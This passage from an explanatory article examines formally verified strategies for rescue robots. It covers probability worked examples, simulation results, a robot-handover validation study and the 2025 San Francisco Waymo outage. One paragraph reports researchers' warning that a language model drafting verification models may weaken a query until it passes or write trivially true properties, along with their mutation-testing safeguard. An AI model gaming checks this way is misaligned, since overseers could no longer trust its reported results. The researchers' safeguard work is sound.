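| Any safe choice | 33 minutes | Certain |
| Fastest among the safe choices | 22.4 minutes | Certain |

A traveller who minimises only the average trip time nearly always drives, and so is more likely to arrive late than one who chooses at random. The safe strategies never use the car, but let the traveller try for a train during roughly the first ten minutes, while there is still time to go back for the bike. The bike is the fallback here, like the call to a first responder by minute 2.

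Sampling the fastest safe strategy shows only that it arrives on time with probability above 0.99. The guarantee that it always does comes from solving the timed game. David and colleagues note that their 2015 version couldn't exhaustively check a learned strategy, so the proof depends on the learner having stayed within the safe choices.

### Is the result "safe by construction"?

Each part of this process gives a different kind of assurance:

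| Part of the process | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Timed game | A worst-case guarantee that the rule holds |
| Learning within the safe strategy | The same guarantee at a lower cost, with no proof that the cost is the lowest possible |
| Learning without a safe strategy | No guarantee |
| Sampling | A statistical estimate of a probability |

None of the query types that David and colleagues list matches FormIDEAble's formula, which minimises a cost while guaranteeing a minimum probability.

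Lestingi and colleagues nevertheless describe the strategies as "safe by construction". They don't print their queries, but they explain that statistical model checking estimates the probability in the constraint. In their test with five survivors and five victims, the safety goal was to complete the rescues without exceeding a cap on calls to first responders. The time limit was part of a separate property, and they estimated its probability by sampling after they had the strategy.

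Reaching the goal is guaranteed in the worst case only if Stratego solves a timed game for that goal before learning. A learning query also contains a goal, but it uses the goal to decide when a simulated run ends and doesn't prevent runs that never reach it. "Safe by construction" is accurate for a rule that the timed game enforces, but too strong for a claim such as "help arrives in time with probability at least 0.9" that is supported only by a sample.

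A team could also reasonably produce several candidate strategies and reject those whose estimated probability falls below the threshold, but every test adds a chance of error. Estimating the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs per candidate. If the team tests ten candidates and wants 95% confidence in all the results together, it can allow each test a 0.5% chance of error, which takes 1,199 runs per candidate.

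Two studies of storm-water ponds suggest that penalising a robot heavily for missing the deadline is weaker than making the deadline a rule. Goorden and colleagues required that the pond never overflow, then minimised pollution among the strategies that satisfied this. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) instead penalised the learner for excess water in a similar pond, with a weight of 10,000. Even after they doubled the size of the outlet, the pond overflowed in an estimated 5.5% of runs, give or take 3.9 percentage points. Some of that rain may have been too heavy for any strategy, but the penalty alone gave no way to tell.

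The most direct option is to calculate the probability numerically instead of sampling. PRISM, another model checker, computes the best achievable probability and produces a strategy that achieves it. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues used it to minimise the average mission time of a drone searching a grid for objects. With one object on a 4×4 grid, the model had about 403,000 states and the calculation took 1.2 seconds. With two objects on a 6×4 grid, the model had about 150 million states and the calculation took 514.5 seconds. Many rescue decisions involve only a few people, so a numerical calculation may be quick enough for them, and it would give the probabilistic guarantee that the formula requires.

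### The ten-minute example with probabilities

The ten-minute example is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose three survivors are nearby. Each agrees to help with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and anyone who agrees does help. A first responder is free with probability 0.7, but the robot can't check this before it calls. For simplicity, everyone takes the longest time allowed: 1 minute for a survivor to answer, 3 more to arrive, and 8 for a first responder. The robot must get help by minute 10 with probability at least 0.9, using as few calls as possible.

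If no first responder is certain to be free, no strategy wins the timed game. The query for Safe would then return no strategy, and Stratego would have no safe strategy to constrain its learning.

If the robot asks two survivors in turn and calls when both have refused, it fails only if both refuse and no first responder is free. The probability of success is

1 − 0.6² × 0.3 = 0.892

If it also asks the third survivor while it makes the call at minute 2, that survivor can still arrive by minute 6. All three survivors must then refuse for the plan to fail, so the probability of success is

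1 − 0.6³ × 0.3 = 0.935

| Strategy | Probability of help by minute 10 | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| Call at once and ask nobody | 0.700 | 1 |
| Ask all three survivors and never call | 0.784 | 0 |
| Ask two survivors, then call | 0.892 | 0.36 |
| Ask two survivors, then call while asking the third | 0.935 | 0.36 |
| Call at once and ask all three survivors | 0.935 | 1 |

Asking the third survivor raises the probability of success above 0.9, which the robot doesn't reach by asking only two and then calling. The average number of calls stays at 0.36, because the robot still calls only when the first two refuse. It can't reduce that number by waiting for the third answer, since a call at minute 3 is too late.

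The number of calls does not include a small extra burden on the first responders. In about one run in ten (0.36 × 0.7 × 0.4), a first responder sets off and the third survivor then agrees to help. The robot would know this at minute 3 and could cancel the call.

A solver can find the better plan only if the model lets the robot ask a survivor while a call is pending, which the six-state model doesn't. Both plans also need 0.36 calls, so the solver has to use the constraint, not just the number of calls, to tell them apart.

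A team could still use a timed game for part of this problem, such as a rule that the robot must have called by minute 2 unless a survivor has agreed to come. That rule concerns only the robot's own actions, so the robot can obey it whatever anybody else does, and the team would have a worst-case guarantee that it will. Learning and sampling could then provide a statistical estimate of the chance that somebody arrives.

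#### How many runs would settle it?

The usual 738 runs aren't enough here. If the sample matched the true probabilities exactly, the interval would be 0.842 to 0.942 for asking two survivors and then calling, and 0.885 to 0.985 with the third survivor. Both intervals contain 0.9, so the team couldn't tell whether either plan meets the requirement.

For 95% confidence that the whole interval lies on the correct side of 0.9, the permitted error must be less than half the distance between 0.9 and the true value. This takes about 6,000 runs for the plan with the third survivor and more than 115,000 for the plan without that survivor. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* describes both estimates and qualitative queries, which test directly whether a probability is above a threshold. Qualitative queries often need fewer runs, but a value as close to 0.9 as 0.892 is difficult for any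 sampling method.

#### When the robot acts on the most probable action

FormIDEAble's definition of a strategy allows randomised choices, which can reduce the number of calls to first responders. After two refusals, the robot could always ask the third survivor but call a first responder only 77% of the time. Help would then arrive in time with probability 0.90, and the average number of calls would fall from 0.36 to 0.28.

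However, FormIDEAble passes only the most probable action to the robot. Here that action is to call, so the robot would always call and the probability of success would rise to 0.935. With a threshold of 0.85, the optimal strategy of this kind calls only 44% of the time. The most probable action is then not to call, and a robot that always follows it succeeds with probability 0.784, which is below the threshold.

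The learned strategies that David and colleagues describe don't have this problem, because they prescribe a single action in each state. A designer who uses a different solver should either make the robot draw its action at random with the stated probabilities or allow only strategies without randomisation. Many people would probably object to deciding by coin toss whether to call a victim's first responder, which is another reason to accept a few more calls.

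#### When the robot plans again after a refusal

Suppose the robot follows the plan with a 0.935 chance of success, and the first two survivors refuse. At minute 2 only the third survivor and a possible first responder are left. The best remaining chance is

1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82

If the loop restarts here and the solver still requires 0.9, it will find no acceptable strategy. This doesn't mean the robot made a mistake, because 0.935 was an average over all the ways the survivors might answer, and these answers were among the worst. A designer has to decide in advance what happens in such cases. The robot could keep to its original plan, or the solver could look for the strategy with the highest remaining chance. Here, both options lead the robot to call and ask the third survivor.

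#### Keeping the hidden identity hidden

A strategy in a PTMDP can depend on everything stored in the model's current state. If the model sets each survivor's identity at the start and stores it in the state, the solver can produce a strategy that uses information the robot doesn't have.

Suppose that in the ten-minute example a survivor complies exactly when they have adopted the shared identity. A robot that could see who had adopted it would go straight to a willing survivor and call only if there were none. Its chance of success would still be 0.935, with only 0.216 calls on average. This calculation would be correct for the model, but no real robot could carry out the strategy because it can't see whether a survivor has adopted the identity.

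Giaquinta and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the hidden objects in their search. They first tried a model type designed for hidden information, but the prototype software couldn't handle the size of their problem. Instead, they left the contents of each square undecided until the drone searched it, then placed an object there with probability *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of objects remaining and *n* the number of unexplored squares. A rescue model can likewise wait until the robot asks a survivor before choosing the answer at random. UPPAAL's learning queries also let the designer list the variables that the strategy may use.

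### Can a language model build the model?

Using FormIDEAble requires people who can write PTMDPs and formal requirements, and few rescue services employ them. In October 2026, Dolog and colleagues, who work on UPPAAL, released an extension that lets a large language model propose models and queries for UPPAAL to check. They tried it with Anthropic's Claude on seven problems, none of which involved a rescue. Some of the problems started from an existing model and the rest from scratch.

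In one problem, a conveyor belt carries red and black boxes, and a piston must push each black box off at the right moment. The model had a single timer that started when a black box passed a sensor. If a second black box arrived too soon, it reset the timer, and the first went past the piston. Claude suspected this fault, a check in UPPAAL confirmed it, and Claude fixed it by giving each black box its own timer. A rescue model with one clock for "minutes since detection" would have the same fault, because finding a second victim would erase the first victim's deadline.

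UPPAAL also revealed mistakes by Claude. In a study of network schedules, Claude predicted that a message would miss its deadline with probability 1 in 64, or about 0.016. Sampling gave an interval from 0.027 to 0.038, which excludes that value. An exhaustive check then found a second way to miss the deadline, which makes the probability 2 in 64, or about 0.031.

A model checker can't catch every mistake. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model may leave out something important, write a property that is true for trivial reasons, or weaken a query until it passes. One of their safeguards is to break the model on purpose and trust a property only if the check then fails. For example, a rescue team could delete the fallback call from its model and check that UPPAAL reports a missed deadline. This test wouldn't reveal a wrong compliance probability.

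Dolog and colleagues found that the models were of high quality and the work was much faster. They ran each problem only once and describe their conclusions as judgements, not measurements.

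## What have the experiments shown?

Gavidia-Calderon et al. and Lestingi et al. tested their systems, IDEA and FormIDEAble, only on simulated people. FormIDEAble emptied the simulated building about as quickly as a robot that always calls a first responder, with fewer calls. How well these results apply to real emergencies depends on the simulator's assumptions about falls, helpers and robots.

### The simulated evacuation

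Both teams used IMPACT+, an extension of the IMPACT simulator. Specialists in social psychology and evacuation wrote IMPACT to study how people leave a transport hub, and checked it against data from evacuation drills. IMPACT is an agent-based model, so each simulated person follows rules for moving, helping and reacting to others, and the evacuation results from their individual decisions.

In IMPACT, people who hurry through a crowded area are more likely to fall. A victim stays on the floor for a fixed time, the fall length, then gets up and heads for the exit. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues added a rescue robot that wanders at random until it finds a victim. It can call a first responder from where it stands, but it has to go up to a survivor to ask for help. They also let helpers shorten the victim's recovery:

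| Helper | Reduction in recovery time per unit of time |
|---|---|
| First responder | 50% |
| Survivor with robot support | 22% |
| Survivor alone | 2% |

The researchers based these percentages on their own understanding of what each helper contributes, not on measurements, so the simulator assumes part of the benefit that the experiments measure. They suggest that a robot could carry oxygen, fluids or sensors for the survivor to use. If the reduction compounds every second, on top of the normal countdown, a six-minute fall ends after roughly 8 seconds with a first responder, 18 seconds with a survivor and the robot, and 105 seconds with a survivor alone.

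Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues also varied how much the robot boosted a survivor's help, from 2% to 40%, with 30 runs for each combination of boost and fall duration. A larger boost shortened the average evacuation when falls lasted 240 or 360 seconds, but made little difference when they lasted 120 or 510 seconds.

In the IMPACT+ simulator, nobody dies and help never makes an injury worse. Even a victim who gets no help eventually walks out, so the simulator measures delay rather than lives saved.

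### IDEA's 13.6%

In IDEA's main test, 800 people left a 400-square-metre space with two exits and eight first responders. Half of them travelled alone and half in groups. The researchers compared IDEA with no robot, a robot that always called a first responder and a robot that always asked a survivor. They ran each option 100 times at each of 20 fall lengths, from 30 to 600 seconds, which they treated as levels of severity. These are the median evacuation times, in seconds, for seven of the 20 levels:

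| Fall length | No robot | Always call | Always ask | IDEA | IDEA's cut against no robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 309.0 | 268.5 | 292.5 | 265.0 | 14.2% |
| 180 | 310.0 | 262.0 | 282.0 | 268.0 | 13.5% |
| 360 | 308.0 | 314.0 | 297.5 | 266.0 | 13.6% |
| 420 | 315.0 | 313.5 | 305.5 | 311.5 | 1.1% |
| 450 | 320.0 | 284.0 | 286.5 | 312.0 | 2.5% |
| 540 | 302.0 | 311.5 | 297.5 | 298.0 | 1.3% |
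| 600 | 310.0 | 292.5 | 298.5 | 272.0 | 12.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a 13.6% cut in median evacuation time, comes from the fall length of 360 seconds. This is the only level at which IDEA was significantly faster than all three alternatives, though the cut isn't the largest in the data. The average cut over the 20 levels is 10.7%.

IDEA had a smaller advantage over a much simpler robot that always called, with a median time that was on average 8.5 seconds shorter. IDEA had the shortest median, or tied for it, at 13 levels, compared with seven for always calling and two for always asking. Still, IDEA was never significantly slower than the best option at any level, while each of the simpler robots was significantly slower at one or more levels.

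Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues suggest that IDEA helps most in emergencies of medium severity, because people cope without it in mild ones and there are too many victims for the available helpers in severe ones. The medians support this explanation only weakly. Compared with no robot, IDEA cuts the median by 12.6% at 510 seconds, 1.3% at 540 and 13.0% at 570, and these jumps between neighbouring levels look more like chance than an effect of severity.

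Fall length is also a doubtful measure of severity. Without a robot, the median evacuation took 309 seconds when falls were set to last 30 seconds and 310 seconds when they were set to last 600. In at least half of the runs with 600-second falls, everybody was out within 310 seconds, so no victim can have stayed on the floor for the full 600. Either few people fell in those runs, or other survivors got the victims up much sooner.

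### FormIDEAble against four alternatives

Lestingi and colleagues tested FormIDEAble in IMPACT+ with the same range of fall lengths, in 4,000 runs in total. In one scenario, they varied the number of evacuees from 150 to 700 and the number of first responders from 1 to 30. The other scenario followed IDEA's test, with 800 evacuees and nine first responders, although the IDEA paper gives eight first responders. They compared FormIDEAble with using no robot, always calling a first responder, always asking survivors, and IDEA.

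They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With enough runs, even a trivial difference passes this test, so they also reported an effect size, the probability that a random run with one system has a higher value than a random run with the other, counting ties as half. An effect size of 0.5 means no difference. By the usual convention, 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one, and anything closer to 0.5 than a small effect is negligible.

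| FormIDEAble compared with | Varied numbers | 800 evacuees, nine first responders |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation time: no robot | Significant, small | Significant, large |
| Evacuation time: always calling | Not significant (*p* = 0.17), negligible | Not significant (*p* = 0.90), negligible |
| Evacuation time: always asking | Significant, negligible | Significant, medium |
| Evacuation time: IDEA | Significant, negligible | Significant, small |
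| First-responder calls: always calling | Significant, negligible | Significant, medium |
| First-responder calls: IDEA | Significant, negligible | Significant, medium |

(Here *p* is the usual statistical *p*-value, not the compliance probability.)

With 800 evacuees, FormIDEAble was faster than every alternative except always calling. The difference between those two was not significant, which doesn't prove they are equally fast, but the negligible effect size makes a large difference unlikely. The reason to prefer FormIDEAble to always calling is therefore that it makes fewer calls.

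Lestingi and colleagues write that FormIDEAble consistently reduced first-responder involvement. The reduction was statistically significant, but it was negligible in size when the numbers varied. If they divided the runs equally among the five options and two scenarios, each comparison had 400 runs on each side, enough to make an effect size of about 0.54 significant. At that size, FormIDEAble would make fewer calls in only about 54 of 100 random pairings, which is a weak reason to install it. The medium effect with 800 evacuees matters more, because first responders were scarce there.

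The IMPACT+ simulator leaves out the main benefit of calling first responders less often. When the robot doesn't need them, the simulated responders walk around at random and tell people which exit to use, whereas a free paramedic in a real emergency might be saving someone's life in another room. The experiment may therefore understate FormIDEAble's value as well as overstate it.

The two studies' results also don't agree well. FormIDEAble was about as fast as always calling and slightly faster than IDEA with 800 evacuees, which suggests that IDEA was a little slower than always calling. In the earlier test, IDEA's median times were slightly shorter on average than those for always calling. The extra first responder may explain the discrepancy, or IDEA's small lead may have been due to chance.

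### Can the model predict whether help will arrive in time?

For each simulated rescue, Lestingi and colleagues compared the time FormIDEAble's model predicted with the time help took in IMPACT+. They then checked whether the model had correctly predicted if the time bound would be met. Precision is the share of "in time" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of in-time rescues that the model had predicted would be in time. They used time bounds of 5 and 10 but did not give the unit.

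| Scenario | Time bound | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied numbers | 5 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Varied numbers | 10 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 800 evacuees | 5 | 0.967 | 0.969 |
| 800 evacuees | 10 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

These figures mean little without the proportion of rescues in which help arrived in time, which Lestingi and colleagues don't report. A program with no model that predicts "in time" for every rescue has a recall of 1.000 and a precision equal to that proportion. If help arrived in time in 99% of rescues under the longer bound, such a program would match FormIDEAble's precision of 0.990 and recall of 1.000.

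A safety team mainly needs a warning when help will be late. Precision and recall don't measure this directly, but it is possible to calculate how many late rescues the model would catch for different success rates. With a precision of 0.932 and a recall of 0.940, 1,000 rescues would give:

| Rescues in time | Late rescues | Late rescues the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 466 (93%) |
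| 800 | 200 | 145 (73%) |
| 930 | 70 | 6 (9%) |

A very good warning system and a nearly useless one could both get these same two scores. Lestingi and colleagues could show which kind theirs is by publishing the number of late rescues and how many of them the model predicted.

When the numbers were varied, about one in 15 "in time" predictions for the shorter bound was wrong, even on the most favourable reading. Changing the simulator broke some of the assumptions in FormIDEAble's model.

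### Enforcing "children first" and a limit on calls

IMPACT+ can't represent every requirement, so Lestingi and colleagues ran two more tests in UPPAAL Stratego, comparing FormIDEAble's strategies with random choices of action.

In the first test, one survivor could help either of two victims, one of them a child, and the distance between survivor and victim varied. When the goal was only to complete a rescue, FormIDEAble shortened the task but didn't consistently raise the probability of rescuing the child. When the goal required prioritizing the child, that probability rose substantially and the task took modestly longer. This is a good reason to state priority rules explicitly, since a robot without them won't reliably put children first.

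The test covers only an easy version of the rule, because with a single rescue to assign, the order of rescues never matters.

The second test, with five survivors and five victims, capped first-responder calls and set a separate time limit of 50, 40 or 30. FormIDEAble made fewer calls than random choice under all three time limits. The two methods had a comparable probability of completing the rescues in time, which fell as the time limit became stricter.

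Lestingi and colleagues present this result as saving scarce resources without loss of safety. That is fair, but it also means the strategy was no better than random choice at meeting the time limit, which was not part of its safety goal. Random choice is a weak standard for an emergency robot, and a fixed rule such as "ask the nearest survivor, then call" would have been a more demanding comparison.

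### How long does the robot have to think?

Computing a strategy took less than 0.15 seconds on average for decisions about one person and less than 0.5 seconds for up to two. The most complex models, with five survivors and five victims, took about 2.25 seconds. Lestingi and colleagues measured these times on an Apple M3 computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a robot's onboard computer may be slower.

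A designer has to allow for the two seconds of solving time, even though it is short compared with a ten-minute deadline. If the robot in the ten-minute example starts computing a new strategy at minute 2, its last safe moment to call, it calls two seconds late and the worst-case guarantee fails. A worst-case guarantee also needs a maximum solving time, and the experiments give only averages. A designer could avoid the problem by computing the strategy in advance or starting a few seconds early.

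The robot also has to estimate the survivor's identity before it can solve anything. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues think this estimate should take milliseconds, because the survivor may otherwise lose interest and leave. They didn't test whether a robot could do this with live audio or video. Neither team tested a crowd with dozens of survivors who could help, and Lestingi and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

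### How much do the results depend on the simulator?

Lestingi and colleagues describe IMPACT+ as independently developed. That is true of the original IMPACT, but IDEA added the robot and the helping effects, and its authors also worked on FormIDEAble. The earlier comparison with evacuation drills can't validate these additions, because drills can show whether simulated crowds move realistically but not whether a robot makes a survivor's help 11 times as effective.

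The predictor that estimates how likely a survivor is to help has a similar problem. Lestingi and colleagues trained it on 100 IMPACT+ runs, then tested both systems in IMPACT+. The simulated survivors followed the same rules in training and testing, but real survivors would not follow those rules. The experiments therefore show how the systems perform when their model of human behaviour comes from the same simulation used to test them.

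The predictor may have contributed little to this advantage. The IDEA study's predictor had a Brier score no better than a constant forecast could achieve. IDEA and FormIDEAble also use distances and the availability of first responders, which the robots that always call or always ask ignore. The advantage could therefore come from choosing whoever is close and free, without using social identity. To test this, the researchers could run FormIDEAble with the same average probability of helping for every survivor. If the results barely changed, the predictor would be unnecessary, and so would collecting data on people's age, gender and culture.

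Most agent-based evacuation models also leave out communication. *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (Templeton, Xi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 70 articles on such models and reports that only 17 of the models simulated it. The review cites research on decontamination in which people were more willing to comply when responders explained what to do and why and gave regular updates. In IMPACT+, the chance that a survivor helps a victim depends on who the two people are and not on the robot's wording, so the simulator can't test whether "That man can't walk, please take his left arm" works better than "Assistance required".

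Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out smoke, sensor failures and the possibility that an untrained helper injures the victim further. They planned laboratory experiments with people. Lestingi and colleagues say that real evacuees may behave differently from simulated ones, and plan to base their probabilities on real data. They also discuss how FormIDEAble could apply to a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, community care for vulnerable older adults and teams of robotics engineers, but did no experiments in those settings.

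### What happened when researchers checked a model against a real robot

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues studied a simpler task in which a robot hands a table leg to a person. They combined model checking, simulation and trials with a real robot called BERT 2. If the methods disagreed, the researchers looked for the cause and corrected the models.

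BERT 2 holds out the object and checks whether the person is looking at it, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. It should let go only if all three are true. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed for use in a factory, and at least 60% for research.

At first, the methods gave very different results. The model checker PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100%, which met both requirements. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot sometimes dropped the object, a failure that the formal model didn't include. In a separate test, the real robot dropped the object in only three of 100 attempts, which showed that the simulation exaggerated the problem.

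Next, ten volunteers each did ten handovers with the robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The pressure sensor failed to detect the person's pull seven times, the location sensor failed three times, and the robot dropped the object twice. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match these failures, after which 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded. One failed because the robot's control software crashed, which hadn't happened in the trials with volunteers.

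Correcting the formal model took more than new numbers. When Webster and colleagues inserted the measured sensor failures, PRISM still calculated almost 100%. The model let each sensor try again and again until it gave the right answer, but the measured rates were failures per handover. Once they allowed only one reading per sensor, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects brought it to 88.2%, and adding software crashes brought it to 88.0%:

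(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The sensor rates use 98 handovers because the robot dropped the object in the other two.

PRISM calculated its first result correctly, but from a wrong model. FormIDEAble's model could contain a similar error. For example, if it assumes that each request to the same survivor has an independent chance of agreement, a robot that asks often enough will almost always succeed in the model, even though a real survivor who has refused twice will probably refuse a third time.

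The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had fitted both models to the trials. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 80% to 94%. This is enough to conclude that the robot met the 60% requirement and missed the 95% one, but not to estimate the rate to within a fraction of a point. New trials would be a better test of the corrected models.

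The simulation and the trials also gave different results for the rule "if the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object". The robot obeyed it in all 446 simulated cases but in only 88 of 98 trials. The simulation's checker counted a person as ready when the sensors reported it, while observers of the trials judged readiness by looking at the person. A rescue robot could have the same problem if its software counts help as having arrived when a sensor detects somebody near the victim.

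FormIDEAble has been through only part of such a process. Lestingi and colleagues compared a formal model with a simulation, but the model's estimates of human behaviour came from a predictor trained on that simulation. Webster and colleagues warn that two methods applied to the same model share its mistakes. The formal model and the simulation overlap only partly, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement with real people's behaviour would be.

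A handover trial is also much easier to run than a rescue trial. The volunteers knew what to do, practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and tried to succeed every time. Eight of the ten had a background in robotics. Webster and colleagues wanted to measure the robot's reliability, so they set to zero the probability that the person loses interest and walks away. That probability is one of the main things a rescue trial would have to measure.

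## What happens to the guarantee when the estimates are wrong?

The best plan in the ten-minute example is to ask two survivors in turn and, if both refuse, to call a first responder while asking a third survivor. This plan gets help to the victim in time with probability 0.935, above the required 0.9. That result depends on the invented assumptions that each survivor complies with probability 0.4, that the survivors decide independently, and that a first responder is free with probability 0.7. A real robot would have to rely on estimates instead, and some of them would be wrong.

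### Changing one assumption at a time

Let *v* be the probability that a first responder is free. With compliance probability *p*, the earlier calculation of the plan's success becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)³ × (1 − *v*)

With *v* at 0.7, this reaches 0.9 only if (1 − *p*)³ is at most one third, so the compliance probability *p* must be at least 0.307.

| Changed assumption | Calculation | Probability of help by minute 10 |
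|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.6³ × 0.3 | 0.935 |
| Each survivor complies with probability 0.31 | 1 − 0.69³ × 0.3 | 0.901 |
| Each survivor complies with probability 0.3 | 1 − 0.7³ × 0.3 | 0.897 |
| All three survivors comply or refuse together | 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.820 |
| First responders are free half the time | 1 − 0.6³ × 0.5 | 0.892 |
| First responders take nine minutes, not eight | 1 − 0.6³ | 0.784 |

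If the survivors all give the same answer, asking the other two after the first refuses adds nothing. But if all three give the same answer only with probability *c*, and otherwise decide independently, the plan still reaches 0.9 as long as *c* is no more than about 0.31.

The travel time has the largest effect because one extra minute makes a call at minute 2 too late to meet this deadline.

A team can use this kind of sensitivity analysis to find where better measurements would help most. Near the original numbers, a drop of one percentage point in *p* lowers the probability of success by about a third of a percentage point, while the same drop in *v* lowers it by about a fifth. But testing one input at a time can miss the combined effect of small errors. If *p* is really 0.35, the plan still succeeds with probability 0.918, and if *v* is really 0.6, with probability 0.914. If both are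 true, the probability falls to 0.890.

### Where the errors come from

FormIDEAble's identity predictor was trained on simulated survivors, but data on real people can also be misleading. Nayyar and Wagner ran experiments in which nearly 70 people heard a smoke alarm and chose whether to follow a robot. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), they assume that such data can predict how other people will behave in other emergencies, but warn that this "only holds to a limited degree". Someone's reaction to a small, unthreatening fire is weak evidence of how people will behave after an explosion.

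Even a small prediction error can make the plan miss its target, as when the predictor estimates 0.4 and the true value is 0.3. Lestingi and colleagues leave to future work how errors in identity prediction affect the safety guarantee. The formula above gives this effect directly for the ten-minute example, but their larger models would need a separate analysis.

Fear can also spread through a crowd and make people refuse together. Nayyar and Wagner note that the behaviour of other evacuees often determines when and how quickly a person leaves. In their earlier simulation experiments, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. A survivor who sees two others refuse and run may well do the same.

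Suppose that a crowd is calm half the time and frightened half the time, and that each survivor complies with probability 0.7 in a calm crowd and 0.1 in a frightened one. The average is still 0.4, so a predictor that always says 0.4 is right on average. But all three survivors refuse with probability

0.5 × 0.3³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.378

The figure would be 0.216 if the survivors were independent, but here it is 0.378. The plan's chance of success therefore falls to 1 − 0.378 × 0.3 = 0.887, which is below the target, even though the estimate for the average survivor is correct.

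A robot's mistakes can change compliance too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues distinguish a small social gaffe, such as standing too close, from a large mistake, such as dropping an object the robot is carrying with a person, which could have a lasting effect on how people deal with the robot. In the Georgia Tech mock fire, a robot's earlier failure didn't stop people from following it, though an error during the emergency stopped some. If survivors watch the robot drop a stretcher and *p* falls to 0.2, the plan succeeds with probability 0.846. Everyone who saw the accident may lose trust at the same moment, which is another way refusals can be correlated.

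### Many robots, few helpers

The estimate that a first responder is free 70% of the time might come from a test with one robot, and it may be wrong once several robots use the same plan.

Suppose that several robots each find a victim at the same time, and that between them they can call only one crew, which is free with probability 0.7. Each robot calls with probability 0.36, when its first two survivors refuse. If more than one robot calls, the crew goes to one of the callers at random. With *n* robots, a robot that calls gets the crew with probability

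0.7 × (1 − 0.64ⁿ) / (0.36*n*)

| Robots sharing the crew | A caller gets the crew | Help by minute 10, for each victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.908 |
| 3 | 0.478 | 0.887 |
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.826 |

With three robots, all three miss the target even though each one's plan passed its check. A frightened crowd makes this worse because it causes many robots to call at once.

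Queues have a similar tipping point. If remote helpers can answer ten requests a minute and eight arrive, they can mostly keep up. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits six minutes.

#### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened to robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic lights were out by noon but caused the cars no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, the assistants took longer to reply, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.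 Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Waymo says that not all of these happened at dark lights, and that some had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully. Waymo says in the same post that it introduced the confirmation requests during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

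Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One assistant for about 43 cars may be enough when cars rarely need help and need it at different times, but a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to need help for the same reason in the same hour.

City emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency management departments, describes 31 calls from dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders. Together the calls took two hours and 36 minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had delayed both the remote assistants and the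 hotline. The hotline therefore added little protection as a backup to the remote assistants.

Demand for first responders also rose that day. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507, and 911 operators took 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785. Most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. A rescue robot that had learned first responders' availability from ordinary days would have overestimated it.

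A stalled Waymo car also stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. That ambulance would have exceeded an eight-minute limit on travel time, so a worst-case guarantee built on the limit would have failed along with the probabilistic one.

The comparison is limited because the robotaxis weren't asking bystanders to rescue anybody, and neither Waymo nor the city describes a formally verified plan that failed. SFMTA also says it often can't use its records to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Still, the case is good evidence that a fallback can work well for single requests and then fail when a shared cause produces many of them.

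In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor queue handling may have lengthened the delays beyond what the shortage of assistants alone would explain, though he calls this speculation. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them could matter, and a system that treats each car as independent may not find the right one. Rescue robots could avoid part of this problem by sending their calls through one dispatcher whose model includes every victim and every crew.

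More staff would also help. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At the March hearing, a Waymo representative couldn't say how many people the company had added to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These limits help someone writing a formal model because they replace a guess about how quickly helpers will respond with a legal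 requirement, although companies can still break the rules in a surge, when the limits matter most.

### Assuming the worst value in a range

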